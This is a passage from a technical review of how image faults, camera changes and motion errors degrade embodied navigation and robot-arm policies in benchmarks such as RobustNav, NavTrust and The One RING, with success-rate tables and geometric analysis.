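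Milder faults also reduced the ObjectNav agent's success more than the PointNav agent's. At level 3, the PointNav agent still succeeded in 97.5% of episodes in low light, 98.8% with motion blur and 94.6% with defocus blur. The ObjectNav agent's success rate in these runs fell from 31.8% without a fault to 21.6% in low light, 18.6% with motion blur and 15.6% with defocus blur.

Success rates don't capture all of the damage in PointNav. Motion blur lowered the success rate by only 3 points, but SPL, which also accounts for path length, fell from 83.1% to 73.4% as the agent took longer routes.

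Faults also do more harm over longer distances. Under spatter, the PointNav agent succeeded in 74.9% of easy episodes, where the target is less than 2.3 m away, but in 10.2% of hard ones. In low light, the figures were 99.4% and 85.3%. Without a fault, the agent did almost equally well at both distances. A longer route gives an impaired agent more opportunities to get stuck, so tests in one small room might underestimate the effect of a damaged image.

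### How much a depth sensor helps

With clean depth readings, the PointNav agent barely relies on its colour images. It succeeds 98.9% of the time under spatter, compared with 33.6% without depth, and low light, blur and noise do not measurably lower its success rate. Only the cracked lens lowers it noticeably, by 3 points.

Depth helps less in ObjectNav, presumably because the shape of a surface often isn't enough to tell a mug from a vase, but it still seems to protect partly against image damage. It adds 4.6 points without a fault and between 10 and 17 points with one. The agent with depth also keeps 52% to 68% of its original success rate under faults, compared with 16% to 35% for the agent without depth. These results don't fit very well with the explanation Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest, that the agent with depth does better under faults mainly because it starts from a higher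 score.

A clean depth sensor next to a badly damaged camera is a favourable assumption. In a supplement, Chattopadhyay and colleagues added noise to the depth readings, based on a model of a real sensor, and repeated part of the PointNav test:

| Colour images | Clean depth | Noisy depth |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 98.5% | 85.3% |
| Low light | 99.5% | 77.9% |
| Speckle noise | 98.7% | 75.1% |

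Noisy depth lowers the agent's score by 13 points even when the colour images are perfect. It also makes the image faults matter again, with low light lowering the score by another 7 points and speckle noise by another 10. In low light, the agent with noisy depth does worse than the agent with no depth sensor, which reached 94.4%. The agent had trained with clean depth and had probably learned to rely on it heavily. Training with noisy depth might avoid this, but the supplement doesn't test that, and it presents the result only as an anecdotal point of reference.

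### Why image classification is a poor guide

Researchers have long tested image classifiers on damaged photographs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues could check directly whether those results predict how agents perform, because their agents' encoder is ResNet-18, a standard network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They applied the same types of fault to ImageNet photographs and measured how often the network's top prediction was still correct.

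Without faults, it was right 69.8% of the time. This fell to 57.7% with a cracked lens, 35.8% in low light, 19.7% under spatter, 10.1% with motion blur, 9.4% with defocus blur and 7.8% with speckle noise. Because the starting scores differ so much, the next table shows the share of the fault-free score that remained in each task with colour images only.

| Fault | ImageNet | PointNav | ObjectNav |
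|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked lens | 83% | 83% | 23% |
| Low light | 51% | 95% | 35% |
| Spatter | 28% | 34% | 22% |
| Motion blur | 14% | 97% | 34% |
| Defocus blur | 13% | 77% | 16% |
| Speckle noise | 11% | 68% | 29% |

Motion blur greatly reduces classification accuracy but hardly affects PointNav. Spatter harms PointNav more than any other corruption does, though three others harm classification more than spatter. A cracked lens harms the classifier least but is one of the more harmful corruptions for ObjectNav.

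The team also tested Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects, after training it on AI2-THOR images, because ImageNet photographs may look too different from AI2-THOR. Its detection score fell from 62.9 to 8.0 under spatter and to 6.6 in low light, whereas spatter was far worse than low light for PointNav.

Classification and navigation need different information from the image. A classifier has to tell apart a thousand categories, some of which differ only in fine detail, and blur removes fine detail first. An agent needs to know only roughly where a sofa is to get around it, and a blurred image still shows that. Spatter adds blobs that hide parts of the scene and may look like obstacles. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it.

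An encoder that does well on damaged photographs may therefore still produce vectors that mislead a navigation policy, and one that does badly may be good enough. The only reliable way to choose an encoder is to run the whole agent on its actual task.

### Other agents and newer results

RobustNav's agents are fairly simple networks from 2021, so better agents may not share their weaknesses. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested Occupancy Anticipation, which builds a map as it moves and won the 2020 Habitat Challenge, a PointNav competition. They ran it in scanned real buildings rather than in AI2-THOR. With colour images alone, its success rate fell from 88.9% to 63.3% in low light and 47.5% under spatter, and its average episode grew from 241 steps to 566 and 728 respectively. Low light reduced this agent's success rate by 26 points, compared with 4 for the simpler agent in RoboTHOR,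 so the small loss in RobustNav's main results is not a general property of low light.

Clean depth again removed nearly all the loss. But under the competition's noisy conditions, the version with depth fell from 65.9% to 41.6% when spatter replaced the usual image noise.

Some agents cope much better. *Robustness of Embodied Point Navigation Agents* (Rajic, 2022) tested two successful entries from the 2021 competition. Both did worse overall under the faults, but one handled several of them easily because its designers had built it to be robust.

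*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent agents, some that search for objects and others that follow written instructions. The tests use Habitat, another simulator of indoor scenes, so they don't directly update the AI2-THOR numbers. The low-light test darkens the image unevenly, as in a room lit by a few lamps, and can add the kind of noise that camera sensors produce in the dark.

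Defocus blur, lens flare and spatter lowered success by about 6% to 7% on average. Low light with sensor noise was the most harmful condition for agents that use only colour images, and it lowered the success of two of them by about 30%. VLFM builds its map from depth and uses a vision-language model to decide where to explore, and its success rate changed by a couple of points at most in low light. Averaged over the faults, VLFM kept 94% of its original success rate, while two agents without depth, NaVid and Uni-NaVid, kept 62% and 64% on one set of instructions.

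These results match RobustNav's on the value of depth, but not on which faults are worst. Spatter was the most harmful image fault for PointNav in RobustNav, but is one of the milder ones here. Severity may explain much of this difference, since Jiang and colleagues set their faults to about half strength, while RobustNav's main results use the maximum. The agents and tasks also differ. A ranking of faults from one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of which fault will harm a different agent most.

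## Camera height, camera position and field of view

Unlike a colour filter, lowering the camera, turning it or changing its field of view makes objects appear in new places or at new sizes in the image, even though nothing in the room has moved. A policy that judges distance from an object's position or size in the image may then get the distance wrong.

### Where objects appear and how large they look

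A simulated camera normally works like a pinhole, with light travelling in straight lines through a single point. Its focal length in pixels, $f$, depends on the width of the image, $W$, and the field of view, $\theta$:

$$f = \frac{W}{2\tan(\theta/2)}$$

An object of width $w$ at a distance $d$ in front of the camera appears $fw/d$ pixels wide. If the camera looks straight ahead from a height $h$, a point on the floor at that distance appears $fh/d$ pixels below the middle of the image.

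Suppose an agent learns to navigate with its camera 1.5 m above the floor, and the camera is then lowered to 0.9 m. A point on the floor 2 m away shifts from 37 to 24 degrees below the horizon. In a 224-pixel image with a 79-degree field of view, it moves from 102 to 61 pixels below the middle. During training, a floor point at that position in the image was 3.3 m away. If the policy judges distance by where floor points appear in the image, it will act as if it had 1.3 m more room than it does, and it may run into furniture.

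Halving the field of view from 79 to 39.5 degrees raises the focal length $f$ from 136 to 312 pixels, so everything looks 2.3 times larger. A chair that is 50 cm wide and 3 m away takes up 52 pixels instead of 23. With the original camera, it would look that large from 1.3 m away.

The next table shows how far away a chair at 3 m would seem to a policy that still interprets images as it did in training.

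| Change after training | Distance suggested by the chair's position on the floor | Distance suggested by its size |
|---|---|---|
| Camera lowered from 1.5 m to 0.9 m | 5.0 m | 3.0 m |
| Camera raised from 0.9 m to 1.5 m | 1.8 m | 3.0 m |
| Field of view halved from 79 to 39.5 degrees | 1.3 m | 1.3 m |

Changing the camera's height makes the two cues indicate different distances, because it does not affect the chair's width in the image. How much this harms the policy depends on which cue it learned to use. A narrower field of view is more misleading, because both cues then indicate the same wrong distance.

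A narrower view also hides part of the room. At a distance of 2 m, the camera covers a strip 1.4 m wide instead of 3.3 m, so a doorway 1 m to the side falls out of view. The view shrinks vertically too, so a level camera 0.9 m above the floor captures the floor only from 2.5 m onwards instead of 1.1 m. An agent that moves 25 cm at a time would lose sight of a low obstacle about ten steps before reaching it.

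A narrow field of view also makes turns more confusing, because the agent has less overlap between the old and new images from which to work out how they fit together. After a 30-degree turn, the two images share 49 degrees of the scene at the original setting but only 9.5 degrees at the narrow one.

### Half the field of view in RobustNav

Chattopadhyay and colleagues narrowed the field of view from 79 to 39.5 degrees for agents that had trained only with the wider view. The table gives the agents' success rates.

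| Task and sensors | 79 degrees | 39.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| PointNav, colour | 98.8% | 42.5% |
| PointNav, colour and depth | 98.5% | 89.1% |
| ObjectNav, colour | 31.1% | 9.8% |
| ObjectNav, colour and depth | 35.6% | 9.9% |

For the PointNav agent with colour images, spatter is the only image fault that does more damage. The agent's GPS and compass still give it the right direction to the target, so it must be failing to get around walls and furniture.

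A depth sensor prevents most of this loss, probably because it measures distance directly, so the agent doesn't have to infer it from the size of objects. With the sensor, the agent still loses 9 points, more than it loses from any other image fault. Depth readings can't help with objects outside the view, and the narrower setting probably crops the depth image too.

In ObjectNav, the depth sensor makes no difference under the narrow view, although it adds about 10 to 17 points under the other image faults. To find an apple, the agent needs to see as much of the room as possible, and it must have the apple in view when it ends the episode. A narrow view makes both harder, and better distance estimates don't solve either problem.

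These results suggest that a narrow view harms PointNav mainly by distorting distances and ObjectNav mainly by keeping things out of sight. The evidence is indirect because Chattopadhyay and colleagues counted collisions and mistimed stops for several faults, but not for the narrow view. Further training under the narrow view recovered only part of the PointNav loss, perhaps because some of the missing information is hard to replace.

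The team also tried to imitate the change by cropping ImageNet photographs to the centre. The classifier kept 65% of its original accuracy, while the colour-only agents kept 43% of their success in PointNav and 31% in ObjectNav. A photograph usually has its subject near the middle, so cropping removes less of what the classifier needs.

### Whether the task itself becomes harder

A narrow view could make navigation slower even for an agent that interprets its images perfectly. The scripted expert that Choi and colleagues used to collect demonstrations for ConPE gives some idea of this effect. In the example domains that differ only in the camera setting, it performed as follows:

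| Camera setting | Average steps per episode | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| 29.7 | 23.3 | 0.92 |
| 46.0 | 35.8 | 0.88 |
| 63.5 (standard) | 9.6 | 0.90 |
| 92.9 | 8.8 | 0.84 |
| 127.0 | 8.6 | 0.82 |

The settings are almost certainly fields of view in degrees. The expert needed more than twice as many steps at 29.7 degrees as at 63.5, and slightly fewer at 127. The expert is a script that doesn't need the camera to find the target, but an ObjectNav episode succeeds only if the target is in view at the end. With a narrow view, the expert therefore has to face the target more precisely before it can stop.

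This explanation probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Turning around takes only six 30-degree turns, but the expert needed 26 extra steps with a 46-degree field of view. Oddly, it also took longer at 46 degrees than at 29.7. Each domain factor had only about ten episodes, so some of these episodes may have started farther from their targets. SPL would not reflect this, because it compares each route with the shortest path for the same episode. The results are good evidence that the task can change with the field of view, but not of how much it changes.

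A wide field of view helps the scripted expert more reliably than it helps a learned policy. Widening it from 63.5 to 127 degrees makes objects look about 3.2 times smaller. In a 224-pixel image, an 8 cm apple 1.5 m away shrinks from about 10 pixels across to 3. A learned policy has to recognise the apple at that size, whereas the expert already has the apple's position.

When Choi and colleagues varied only the camera, the learned policy ConPE succeeded in 78.1% of episodes and EmbCLIP, its frozen-CLIP baseline, in 71.6%. ConPE did worse on only two of the other nine factors and EmbCLIP on only one, so the camera was among the harder factors for both.

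It is less clear which camera setting varied. The main text and results table call this factor "camera position", but the appendix on the AI2-THOR domains lists field of view instead and doesn't mention position or height. The values in the example domains also fit field of view. These results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of moving the camera up or down.

### Transfer to other robot bodies

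Moving a policy to a different robot usually changes the camera's height, angle and field of view, as well as the shape of the body. For CAPO, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on ManipulaTHOR, AI2-THOR's agent with an arm, and ran it without further training on simulated versions of Stretch RE1, a slim wheeled robot with a tall mast, and LoCoBot, a small wheeled research robot. Their cameras sit at different heights from ManipulaTHOR's.

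Zhang and colleagues describe the transfer as successful, but they support this only with images and a written description. They don't report success rates, the number of episodes or a comparison with other methods on these robots. CAPO's 86% success rate in unseen domains doesn't replace these missing results, because camera height was not among the ten factors that varied there. The experiment shows that the policy can complete some episodes on another body, but not how often.

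*The One RING* (Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues, 2024) tested several navigation policies on simulated robots in AI2-THOR, using 200 object-search tasks in 200 different scenes. One of the policies, FLaRe, was trained only on a Stretch robot with two cameras. The paper's own policy, RING, was trained on a million randomly generated robot bodies, none copied from a real robot.

| Robot in the test | FLaRe | RING |
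|---|---|---|
| Stretch, two cameras (used to train FLaRe) | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| Stretch, "Nav Cam" set-up | 55.5% | 74.0% |
| Stretch, factory set-up | 38.0% | 72.0% |
| LoCoBot | 21.5% | 66.5% |
| Unitree A1, a low four-legged robot | 27.0% | 72.0% |

The three Stretch rows show the effect of the camera most clearly, because they use the same robot with different camera set-ups. FLaRe scored 44 points lower with the factory set-up than with the one it was trained on. LoCoBot and the A1 also have different bodies, so the further losses on those robots are not due to the camera alone.

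RING's success rate was between 66.5% and 76.0% on all five. On the original Stretch it scored 6 points below FLaRe, a difference that could be due to chance with 200 tasks. On the A1 it did better than PoliFormer, a policy trained specifically on that robot, which reached 55.3%. Eftekhar and colleagues suggest that low cameras with a narrow view make reinforcement learning from scratch hard, and that experience with many bodies makes it easier.

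Each of RING's training bodies was an invisible box between 0.3 and 1.5 m tall, with one or two cameras at random places inside it. The main camera could be anywhere from 0.3 m above the floor to the top of the box. Its horizontal field of view ranged from 40 to 120 degrees, and its tilt ranged from 20 degrees in one vertical direction to 40 in the other. The box's width and center of rotation also varied. RING first learned from a million expert demonstrations with these bodies and then from 40 million steps of reinforcement learning.

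RING also had more training data than FLaRe, which could explain part of its advantage. But more data from a single body doesn't seem to be enough. SPOC, an imitation-learning policy, was trained on 2.3 million Stretch demonstrations, and its success rate still fell from 60.0% on Stretch to 24.0% on LoCoBot. Training on varied bodies therefore probably matters more than the amount of data, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of varied cameras from that of varied body shapes.

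### Working out the camera from the images

RING does not receive its camera height, field of view or body size as input. In a separate experiment, Eftekhar and colleagues gave one version of the policy a list of 19 numbers describing the body and cameras. On 2,000 random bodies, that version had a success rate of 69.4%, compared with 67.6% for the version without this information. A difference this small could be due to chance.

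One possible reason is that a policy with a memory can work out much of this from how its images change. If the agent moves 20 cm towards a chair 2 m away, the chair grows by 11% in the image, whatever the field of view. The policy can therefore work out the chair's distance from its rate of growth, even when its size is misleading. When the agent turns by 30 degrees, the number of pixels the scene shifts by depends on the field of view. A policy that always trains with the same camera doesn't need to learn any of this, because it can judge distance well enough from an object's size.

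An agent cannot learn everything about its body from images alone. In one example, Eftekhar and colleagues gave a tall agent an unusually low camera. The agent tried to go under a bed, hit it and then went around it. It had apparently inferred from the low viewpoint that its body was low, and it corrected this only after the collision. Learning through collisions could be expensive with a real robot.

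RING also worked outside the simulator, completing 83.3% of 18 tasks on a real Stretch robot and 72.2% with the robot's factory camera set-up. In another test, five people of different heights walked through a kitchen with a phone camera and followed a policy's instructions. They reached the target in 73.3% of 15 attempts with RING and in 40.0% with FLaRe. These samples are small, but they suggest that RING's tolerance of different viewpoints isn't limited to AI2-THOR's images.

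### Camera position and the robot arm

A robot arm working at a table doesn't have to search a room, as a navigation agent does, so the main danger of a camera change is that the arm reaches for the wrong place.

In Factor World, Xie and colleagues found that new camera positions and new object textures caused the largest generalization gaps. New table textures and table positions caused the next largest, followed by new backgrounds, while distractor objects and lighting caused the smallest. The largest gap was about 40 percentage points with 5 training environments, but every gap was below 10 points with 100.

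This ranking depends on how much each factor varied. The camera moved by at most 2.5 cm in each direction, yet this was about as harmful as completely new object textures. The gap roughly doubled as the range widened to 7.5 cm, so the camera would probably have been the hardest factor by a clear margin if the team had used this widest range for the ranking.

"Camera position" is also a slightly misleading name, because the camera turned as well. Xie and colleagues describe its orientation with a quaternion, a set of four numbers, and allowed each number to change by up to 0.025 in the narrowest range. That change in one number can turn the camera by about 3 degrees. If the camera is 1 m from the table, a 3-degree turn moves the point it aims at by 5 cm, twice the 2.5 cm shift in its position. Much of the measured effect may therefore come from the change in the camera's direction.

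When a camera turns, near and distant objects move together in the image and no new surfaces come into view from behind them, so software could largely undo the change by warping the image. Moving the camera sideways by 7.5 cm shifts an object 0.5 m away by 8.5 degrees but one 2 m away by only 2.1 degrees, and it reveals some surfaces and hides others. Undoing this requires knowing the distance to everything in the image.

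A small camera shift can make the arm miss. The policies in Factor World receive the camera image and the numerical position of the robot's hand. When the camera moves, the hand's numerical position stays the same, but the block appears somewhere else in the image. If the policy has learned a fixed mapping from places in the image to places on the table, shifting the camera 2.5 cm to the left will make the block seem 2.5 cm too far to the right. The hand will then go to the wrong spot, even though the policy recognises the block correctly.

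Moving the table can produce a very similar image to moving the camera but require a different action. If the table and the block on it shift 2.5 cm to the right, the hand must also move 2.5 cm further right, whereas its target stays the same if the camera shifts 2.5 cm to the left. The policy can distinguish these cases only by other things in view, such as the arm or the background. This may be one reason changes in camera position and table position are both hard for the policy, though Xie and colleagues didn't test it.

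Moving the camera doesn't make the arm's task itself harder. In Choi and colleagues' Meta-World examples, the scripted expert averaged 48 steps at both camera positions they compared with nothing else changed. Any drop in performance from moving the camera must therefore come from the learned policy. The size of that drop in Meta-World remains unknown, because Choi and colleagues report success rates there only for combinations of factors.

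### The same changes on a real robot

Xie and colleagues also tested a real robot that picks up objects such as a drink can or a bag of crisps from a counter. Its policy uses RT-1, a network that takes a written instruction and the last six camera images. The team trained it on more than 115,000 demonstrations that people had recorded. They then changed one factor at a time, with 12 trials for each new setting:

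| Change | New settings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.7% |
| Background | 3 | 88.9% |
| Lighting | 2 | 83.3% |
| Distractor objects | 3 | 80.6% |
| Table texture | 3 | 52.8% |
| Camera direction | 2 | 45.8% |

With a new camera direction, the robot succeeded in only 11 of 24 trials. Even with so few trials, this drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between the effects of camera direction and table texture is much less certain, as is the order of the three easiest factors.

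The ranking is similar to the one from simulation, except that new backgrounds were the easiest change for the real robot. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because its training data already contained many different backgrounds. They also covered the counter and the wall behind it, in turn, with the same patterned paper. The paper lowered success by about 3 points on the wall and by 39 on the counter, so the pattern did far more damage close to the objects that the robot had to grasp.

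To change the camera direction, the team turned the robot's head, where its cameras are, without moving its base. The demonstrations had started from varied base positions, so they showed the counter from many places, but the head was always at the same angle. The policy's success rate halved when the head pointed in a new direction, so varying the camera's position during training did not make the policy robust to a change in camera direction.

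## Step size, turning angle and motion errors in navigation

A navigation agent sends commands such as "move ahead" or "turn left", but how far each command moves the robot depends on its body and the floor. A different robot may carry out every command exactly but move 10 cm at a time instead of 25 cm. A faulty one may execute the usual movement inaccurately, for example because a wheel slips. ConPE and CAPO test exact movements of different sizes, while RobustNav tests errors in the usual ones.

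### How many actions a route takes

If a route has length $L$ and requires turns that add up to an angle $\Theta$, the number of actions is about

$$N = \frac{L}{\delta} + \frac{\Theta}{\psi} + 1$$

where $\delta$ is the length of one step and $\psi$ is the angle of one turn. The 1 is for the "end" action. The formula leaves out actions that tilt the camera.

The scripted expert that Choi and colleagues used averaged 9.6 actions per episode in the standard setting, 24.9 with 5-degree turns and 110 with 1 cm steps, which fits the formula. Replacing one 30-degree turn with six 5-degree turns adds five actions, so the 15 extra actions imply about three turns per episode. Replacing one 25 cm step with 25 steps of 1 cm adds 24 actions, so the 100 extra actions imply about four steps, or about 1 m. Three turns, four steps and the "end" action account for eight of the 9.6 actions in the standard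 setting, leaving one or two for tilting the camera.

The expert's SPL was higher with 1 cm steps than with 25 cm steps (0.97 against 0.90), probably because short steps let it follow the shortest path more closely. By SPL alone, the 1 cm setting looks like the easiest of the ten examples, even though it takes eleven times as many actions.

### When the step limit makes a task impossible

With 1 cm steps, 300 actions cover at most 3 m, even if the agent never turns. A PointNav agent may stop 20 cm short of the target, so a perfect navigator would fail whenever the shortest path is longer than about 3.2 m. It would fail all of RobustNav's hard PointNav episodes, which start at 4.4 m, although RobustNav doesn't test steps this short. CAPO's limit of 500 actions would allow about 5 m.

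The next table applies the formula to a 4 m route with 180 degrees of turning.

| Step | Turn | Actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 30 degrees | 23 |
| 25 cm | 5 degrees | 53 |
| 10 cm | 15 degrees | 53 |
| 1 cm | 30 degrees | 407 |

Only the 1 cm setting exceeds RobustNav's limit, so for moderate changes in step size, the limit should matter only if the agent also wanders or gets stuck.

The 500-action limit also explains less than half of CAPO's failures. In the unseen domains, CAPO's agent failed in 13.6% of episodes, and Zhang and colleagues report an average episode length of 32 actions. At most 6.4% of episodes can have lasted the full 500 actions, because a larger share would alone have pushed the average above 32. The agent must therefore have ended most of the failed episodes itself. The low average also suggests that very short steps were rare in these domains, since even the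 expert needed 110 actions with 1 cm steps.

Long steps can also make the agent step over the target. In PointNav, it has to stop inside a circle 40 cm across. If it walks straight through the middle in 25 cm steps, at least one step will end inside the circle. With 50 cm steps, it will step over the circle about one time in five and have to turn back.

### How step size changes the images

Shorter steps and smaller turns also make successive images more alike. With ConPE's standard camera, a chair 50 cm wide and 2 m away is about 45 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. A 25 cm step towards the chair increases its width to 52 pixels, while a 1 cm step adds only a quarter of a pixel. A 30-degree turn moves an object about 105 pixels, from the middle of the image almost to its edge, while a 5-degree turn moves it 16 pixels.

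A policy without memory would hardly detect a change in step size, because it processes each image separately. But the policies in RobustNav and CAPO are recurrent, so they keep a vector of numbers as memory and update it after every image. CAPO's policy also receives its own previous action, so it can learn how "move ahead" normally changes the view. During training, an almost unchanged image after "move ahead" usually meant that something was blocking the way. A policy that takes 1 cm steps may therefore turn away from a clear path as if it had hit a wall, though no study has tested this directly.

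With shorter steps, the agent also receives more images as it moves between two places. To remember a doorway 1 m after passing it, the agent must retain it for four steps at 25 cm but 100 steps at 1 cm. CAPO's agent finishes an episode in its training domains in 18 actions on average, so it gets little practice at remembering anything for 100 steps.

Some large models may be especially poor at detecting small movements. *Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) studied three models that control a robot as it follows a person through simulated buildings in Habitat. To save computation, two of the models store the current image as an 8 by 8 grid of features but shrink each recent one to 2 by 2. Small networks trained to estimate the camera's movement from two successive images recovered at most half as much information about small movements when the earlier image was shrunk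 to 2 by 2.

Neither the ConPE study nor the CAPO study isolates the effect of a new step size or turning angle, so it is unclear how much either change alone lowers success. CAPO's success in unseen domains falls from 86.4% to 78.2% without the action-based part of its training, but that part also covers field of view and camera tilt. The clearest evidence comes from RobustNav, because one of its motion errors has the same effect as a new step size.

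### RobustNav's motion errors

Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained their agents with a little noise, based on measurements of a real LoCoBot. The standard deviation was 0.5 cm for a 25 cm step and 0.5 degrees for a 30-degree turn, so the agents had never experienced perfectly exact movement. The tests add larger errors:

| Error | Effect on a 25 cm step | Effect on a 30-degree turn |
|---|---|---|
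| Constant bias | 5, 10 or 15 cm too long or too short for the whole episode | 5, 10 or 15 degrees too large or too small for the whole episode |
| Random bias | new random length each time, with a standard deviation of 10 cm | new random angle each time, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees |
| Drift | the robot moves 10 degrees to the left or right of where it faces | none |
| Motor failure | none | turns to the left, or turns to the right, do nothing |

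The two kinds of bias stand in for friction, because RoboTHOR could not simulate floors with different surfaces. Constant bias imitates a floor that is slippery or rough throughout, and random bias imitates one with slippery and rough patches. With a constant bias, the agent moves between 10 and 40 cm per step and between 15 and 45 degrees per turn. Apart from the usual small noise, this is the same as giving it a new step size and turning angle.

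Under drift, a 25 cm step moves the robot sideways by

$$0.25 \times \sin 10^\circ \approx 0.043 \text{ m}$$

or 4.3 cm, and forward by 24.6 cm. The robot still faces the same way, so the camera points 10 degrees away from the direction of travel. If the robot tries to walk parallel to a wall 30 cm away and drifts towards it, it will reach the wall after about seven steps.

A real robot may drift less than the simulated one in RobustNav. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (2026), a benchmark for models that explore buildings, uses a noise model from Habitat and PyRobot, a software package for robotics research. In the standard version of the noise model, a 25 cm step moves the robot 0.9 cm sideways on average and turns it about half a degree. Ten uncorrected steps would put it at most about 18 cm off course, compared with 43 cm under RobustNav's drift.

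Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested their agents with PyRobot noise. The table gives the success rates.

| Error | PointNav, colour | PointNav, colour and depth | ObjectNav, colour | ObjectNav, colour and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 98.5% | 31.1% | 35.6% |
| Constant bias | 92.8% | 93.4% | 31.5% | 32.0% |
| Random bias | 94.7% | 96.7% | 30.9% | 35.6% |
| Drift | 95.7% | 93.4% | 29.7% | 34.1% |
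| PyRobot noise | 96.0% | 95.5% | 32.5% | 36.4% |
| Motor failure | 20.6% | 20.6% | 4.2% | 6.4% |

Apart from motor failure, no error lowers the success rate of the PointNav agent with colour images by more than 6 points. In ObjectNav, most changes for the agent with colour images are small enough to be due to chance. Drift may be an exception, since it lowers average success over three test runs from 31.8% to 28.6%.

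A depth sensor doesn't protect against motion errors the way it does against damaged images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that depth consistently improves resistance to motion errors, but in PointNav the agent with depth does worse than the one without it under drift, and no better under motor failure. In ObjectNav it does better under every error, but its lead is about the same as, or smaller than, when there are no errors. This makes sense because a depth sensor shows where the walls are but not what the agent's next movement will do.

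Motion errors can also make successful routes less direct, which the success rate does not measure. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives a rough measure of directness. For the PointNav agent with colour images, this figure is 84% without an error, 80% under drift and 71% under PyRobot noise. It is not clear why PyRobot noise lengthens routes more than drift does.

Under constant bias the figure stays at 84%. The agent seems to handle the bias fully in most episodes and fail completely in a few. One possible reason is that the longest steps, at 40 cm, are as long as the success circle is wide, so an agent that passes slightly off-centre can easily step over it. The paper doesn't give results for each step size, which would show whether the failures come from episodes with the longest steps.

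### Why most motion errors do little harm

An agent that planned its whole route in advance and followed it blindly would do very badly under these errors. On a straight 4 m walk, a 10-degree drift would take it about 70 cm off course, more than three times the error PointNav allows. Over the same distance, steps that were 10 cm too long would make it overshoot by 1.6 m.

RobustNav's agents choose one action at a time. After each step they receive a new image, and in PointNav the GPS and compass also give the new distance and direction to the target. If the robot has drifted to the right, the target appears further to the left, and the agent turns left once the difference is large enough. The agent can therefore correct the error without knowing what caused it.

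Drift also doesn't make the task much harder in open space. An agent that turns in 30-degree steps can travel in only 12 directions, and drift rotates all 12 by the same 10 degrees. Since targets can lie in any direction, the new set is on average as good as the old one. Drift should matter more in doorways and along walls, where an agent that moves at 10 degrees to the direction it faces is more likely to hit something.

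The ObjectNav results suggest that camera images alone can provide enough feedback, because those agents have no GPS or compass and still lose little performance. The comparison is imperfect because the ObjectNav agents already fail in about 70% of episodes. A better test would remove the PointNav agent's GPS and compass or make them less accurate. RobustNav's sensor gives the exact position, whereas many real robots estimate their position from their own movements. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* models such an estimate with typical errors of 2% of the distance travelled, along with errors in the heading.

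*FloorPlan-VLN* (2026), whose agent navigates with a floor plan and written instructions, also found that feedback can limit the effect of motion errors. Small errors in each movement added up to a large drift when the robot repeated a fixed list of actions, but the success rate stayed fairly stable when the agent could choose its own actions.

Feedback helps only if the policy responds sensibly to the unexpected view. *NavWAM* (2026) describes a real robot whose model predicts future images and plans several actions at once. In one failure, the robot turned too far left, probably because of wheel friction. The model then made a poor prediction from the unfamiliar viewpoint, and the robot followed the resulting plan until it collided. This is a single example, but it shows how a movement error can lead to a perception error.

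### Lasting errors in newer agents

Recent AI2-THOR studies have done little to update these results. *SpikingNav* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a new type of policy in RoboTHOR with RobustNav's image faults but not its motion errors. CAPO's tests vary the size of movements but don't add errors to them.

The most detailed recent evidence therefore comes from Habitat. Zlotnikov and colleagues added three disturbances to the movements of their person-following robots: a steady push in one direction, random gusts, and a constant turn to one side while moving. At the highest severity, the push was about 9 cm per step, or 48% of the Uni-NaVid model's normal step. The table shows how much of its normal success each model lost.

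| Model | Steady push | Random gusts | Turn to one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 66% | 36% | 54% |
| LightNav-0 | 47% | 19% | 7% |
| OmTrackVLA | 59% | 33% | 80% |

A steady push did more harm than gusts of the same size in all three models. Random errors partly cancel out, but constant errors add up unless the agent corrects them. After 16 steps, a random error of 10 cm per step typically adds up to 40 cm, and a constant one to 1.6 m. This may also explain why constant bias does slightly more harm than random bias in RobustNav's PointNav test.

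These losses are much larger than RobustNav's, but the tests are also harsher. RobustNav's drift is only 17% of a step, and its targets stay still. A robot following a walking person may fall behind if something pushes it backwards, even if it responds perfectly.

The models' weaknesses also differ. A constant turn hardly affects LightNav-0, while OmTrackVLA loses most of its success. Testing only one kind of motion error is therefore not enough to show which agent is more robust.

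### When the robot can turn only one way

In RobustNav, motor failure reduces PointNav success from 98.8% to 20.6%, a larger drop than any of the image faults causes. Yet the robot can still face in every direction. If left turns don't work, eleven right turns of 30 degrees (330 degrees in total) leave it facing 30 degrees to the left of where it started. Over those turns, the normal noise would make the final direction wrong by less than 2 degrees on average.

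The longest PointNav route is 9.6 m, which takes about 40 steps of 25 cm. The step limit leaves another 260 actions, enough for 23 of these detours at eleven turns each. An agent with information about the fault could probably succeed in nearly every episode.

The trained agents seem to succeed mainly when they don't need the broken turn. Their successful routes were about as direct as normal ones. If a typical route turns in two places, and each turn is equally likely to be left or right, a quarter of all routes would avoid the broken direction, which is close to the observed success rate of 20.6%. This is only a rough estimate, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't report how often the agents turned in each direction.

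The agents have little chance to discover the detour in training, because both turns always work and turning the long way round only wastes time. The penalty for the detour is small, since ten extra turns subtract 0.1 from the reward and a success adds 10. But the agents can't learn the detour during the test, because they receive no reward and their policies don't change.

A failed turn also leaves the image and compass reading unchanged, so the policy is likely to choose the same turn again. A policy with memory could detect the lack of change, but it has probably never had to respond to a broken turn.

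The agent would have to go against its training for only some of the eleven right turns. If the target starts 30 degrees to the left, it is directly behind the agent after five right turns and 150 degrees to the right after a sixth. From then on, the agent's habit of turning the shorter way would complete the detour. Failed left turns don't undo progress, since they leave the agent's heading unchanged.

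An agent that sometimes chose actions at random could therefore escape by luck. If it kept trying to turn left but chose a right turn 5% of the time, it would need 100 actions on average to make five right turns. At 1%, it would need 500 on average and would usually run out of time. Reinforcement learning tends to make such unhelpful choices rare, so a well-trained agent may be less likely to escape than a poorly trained one.

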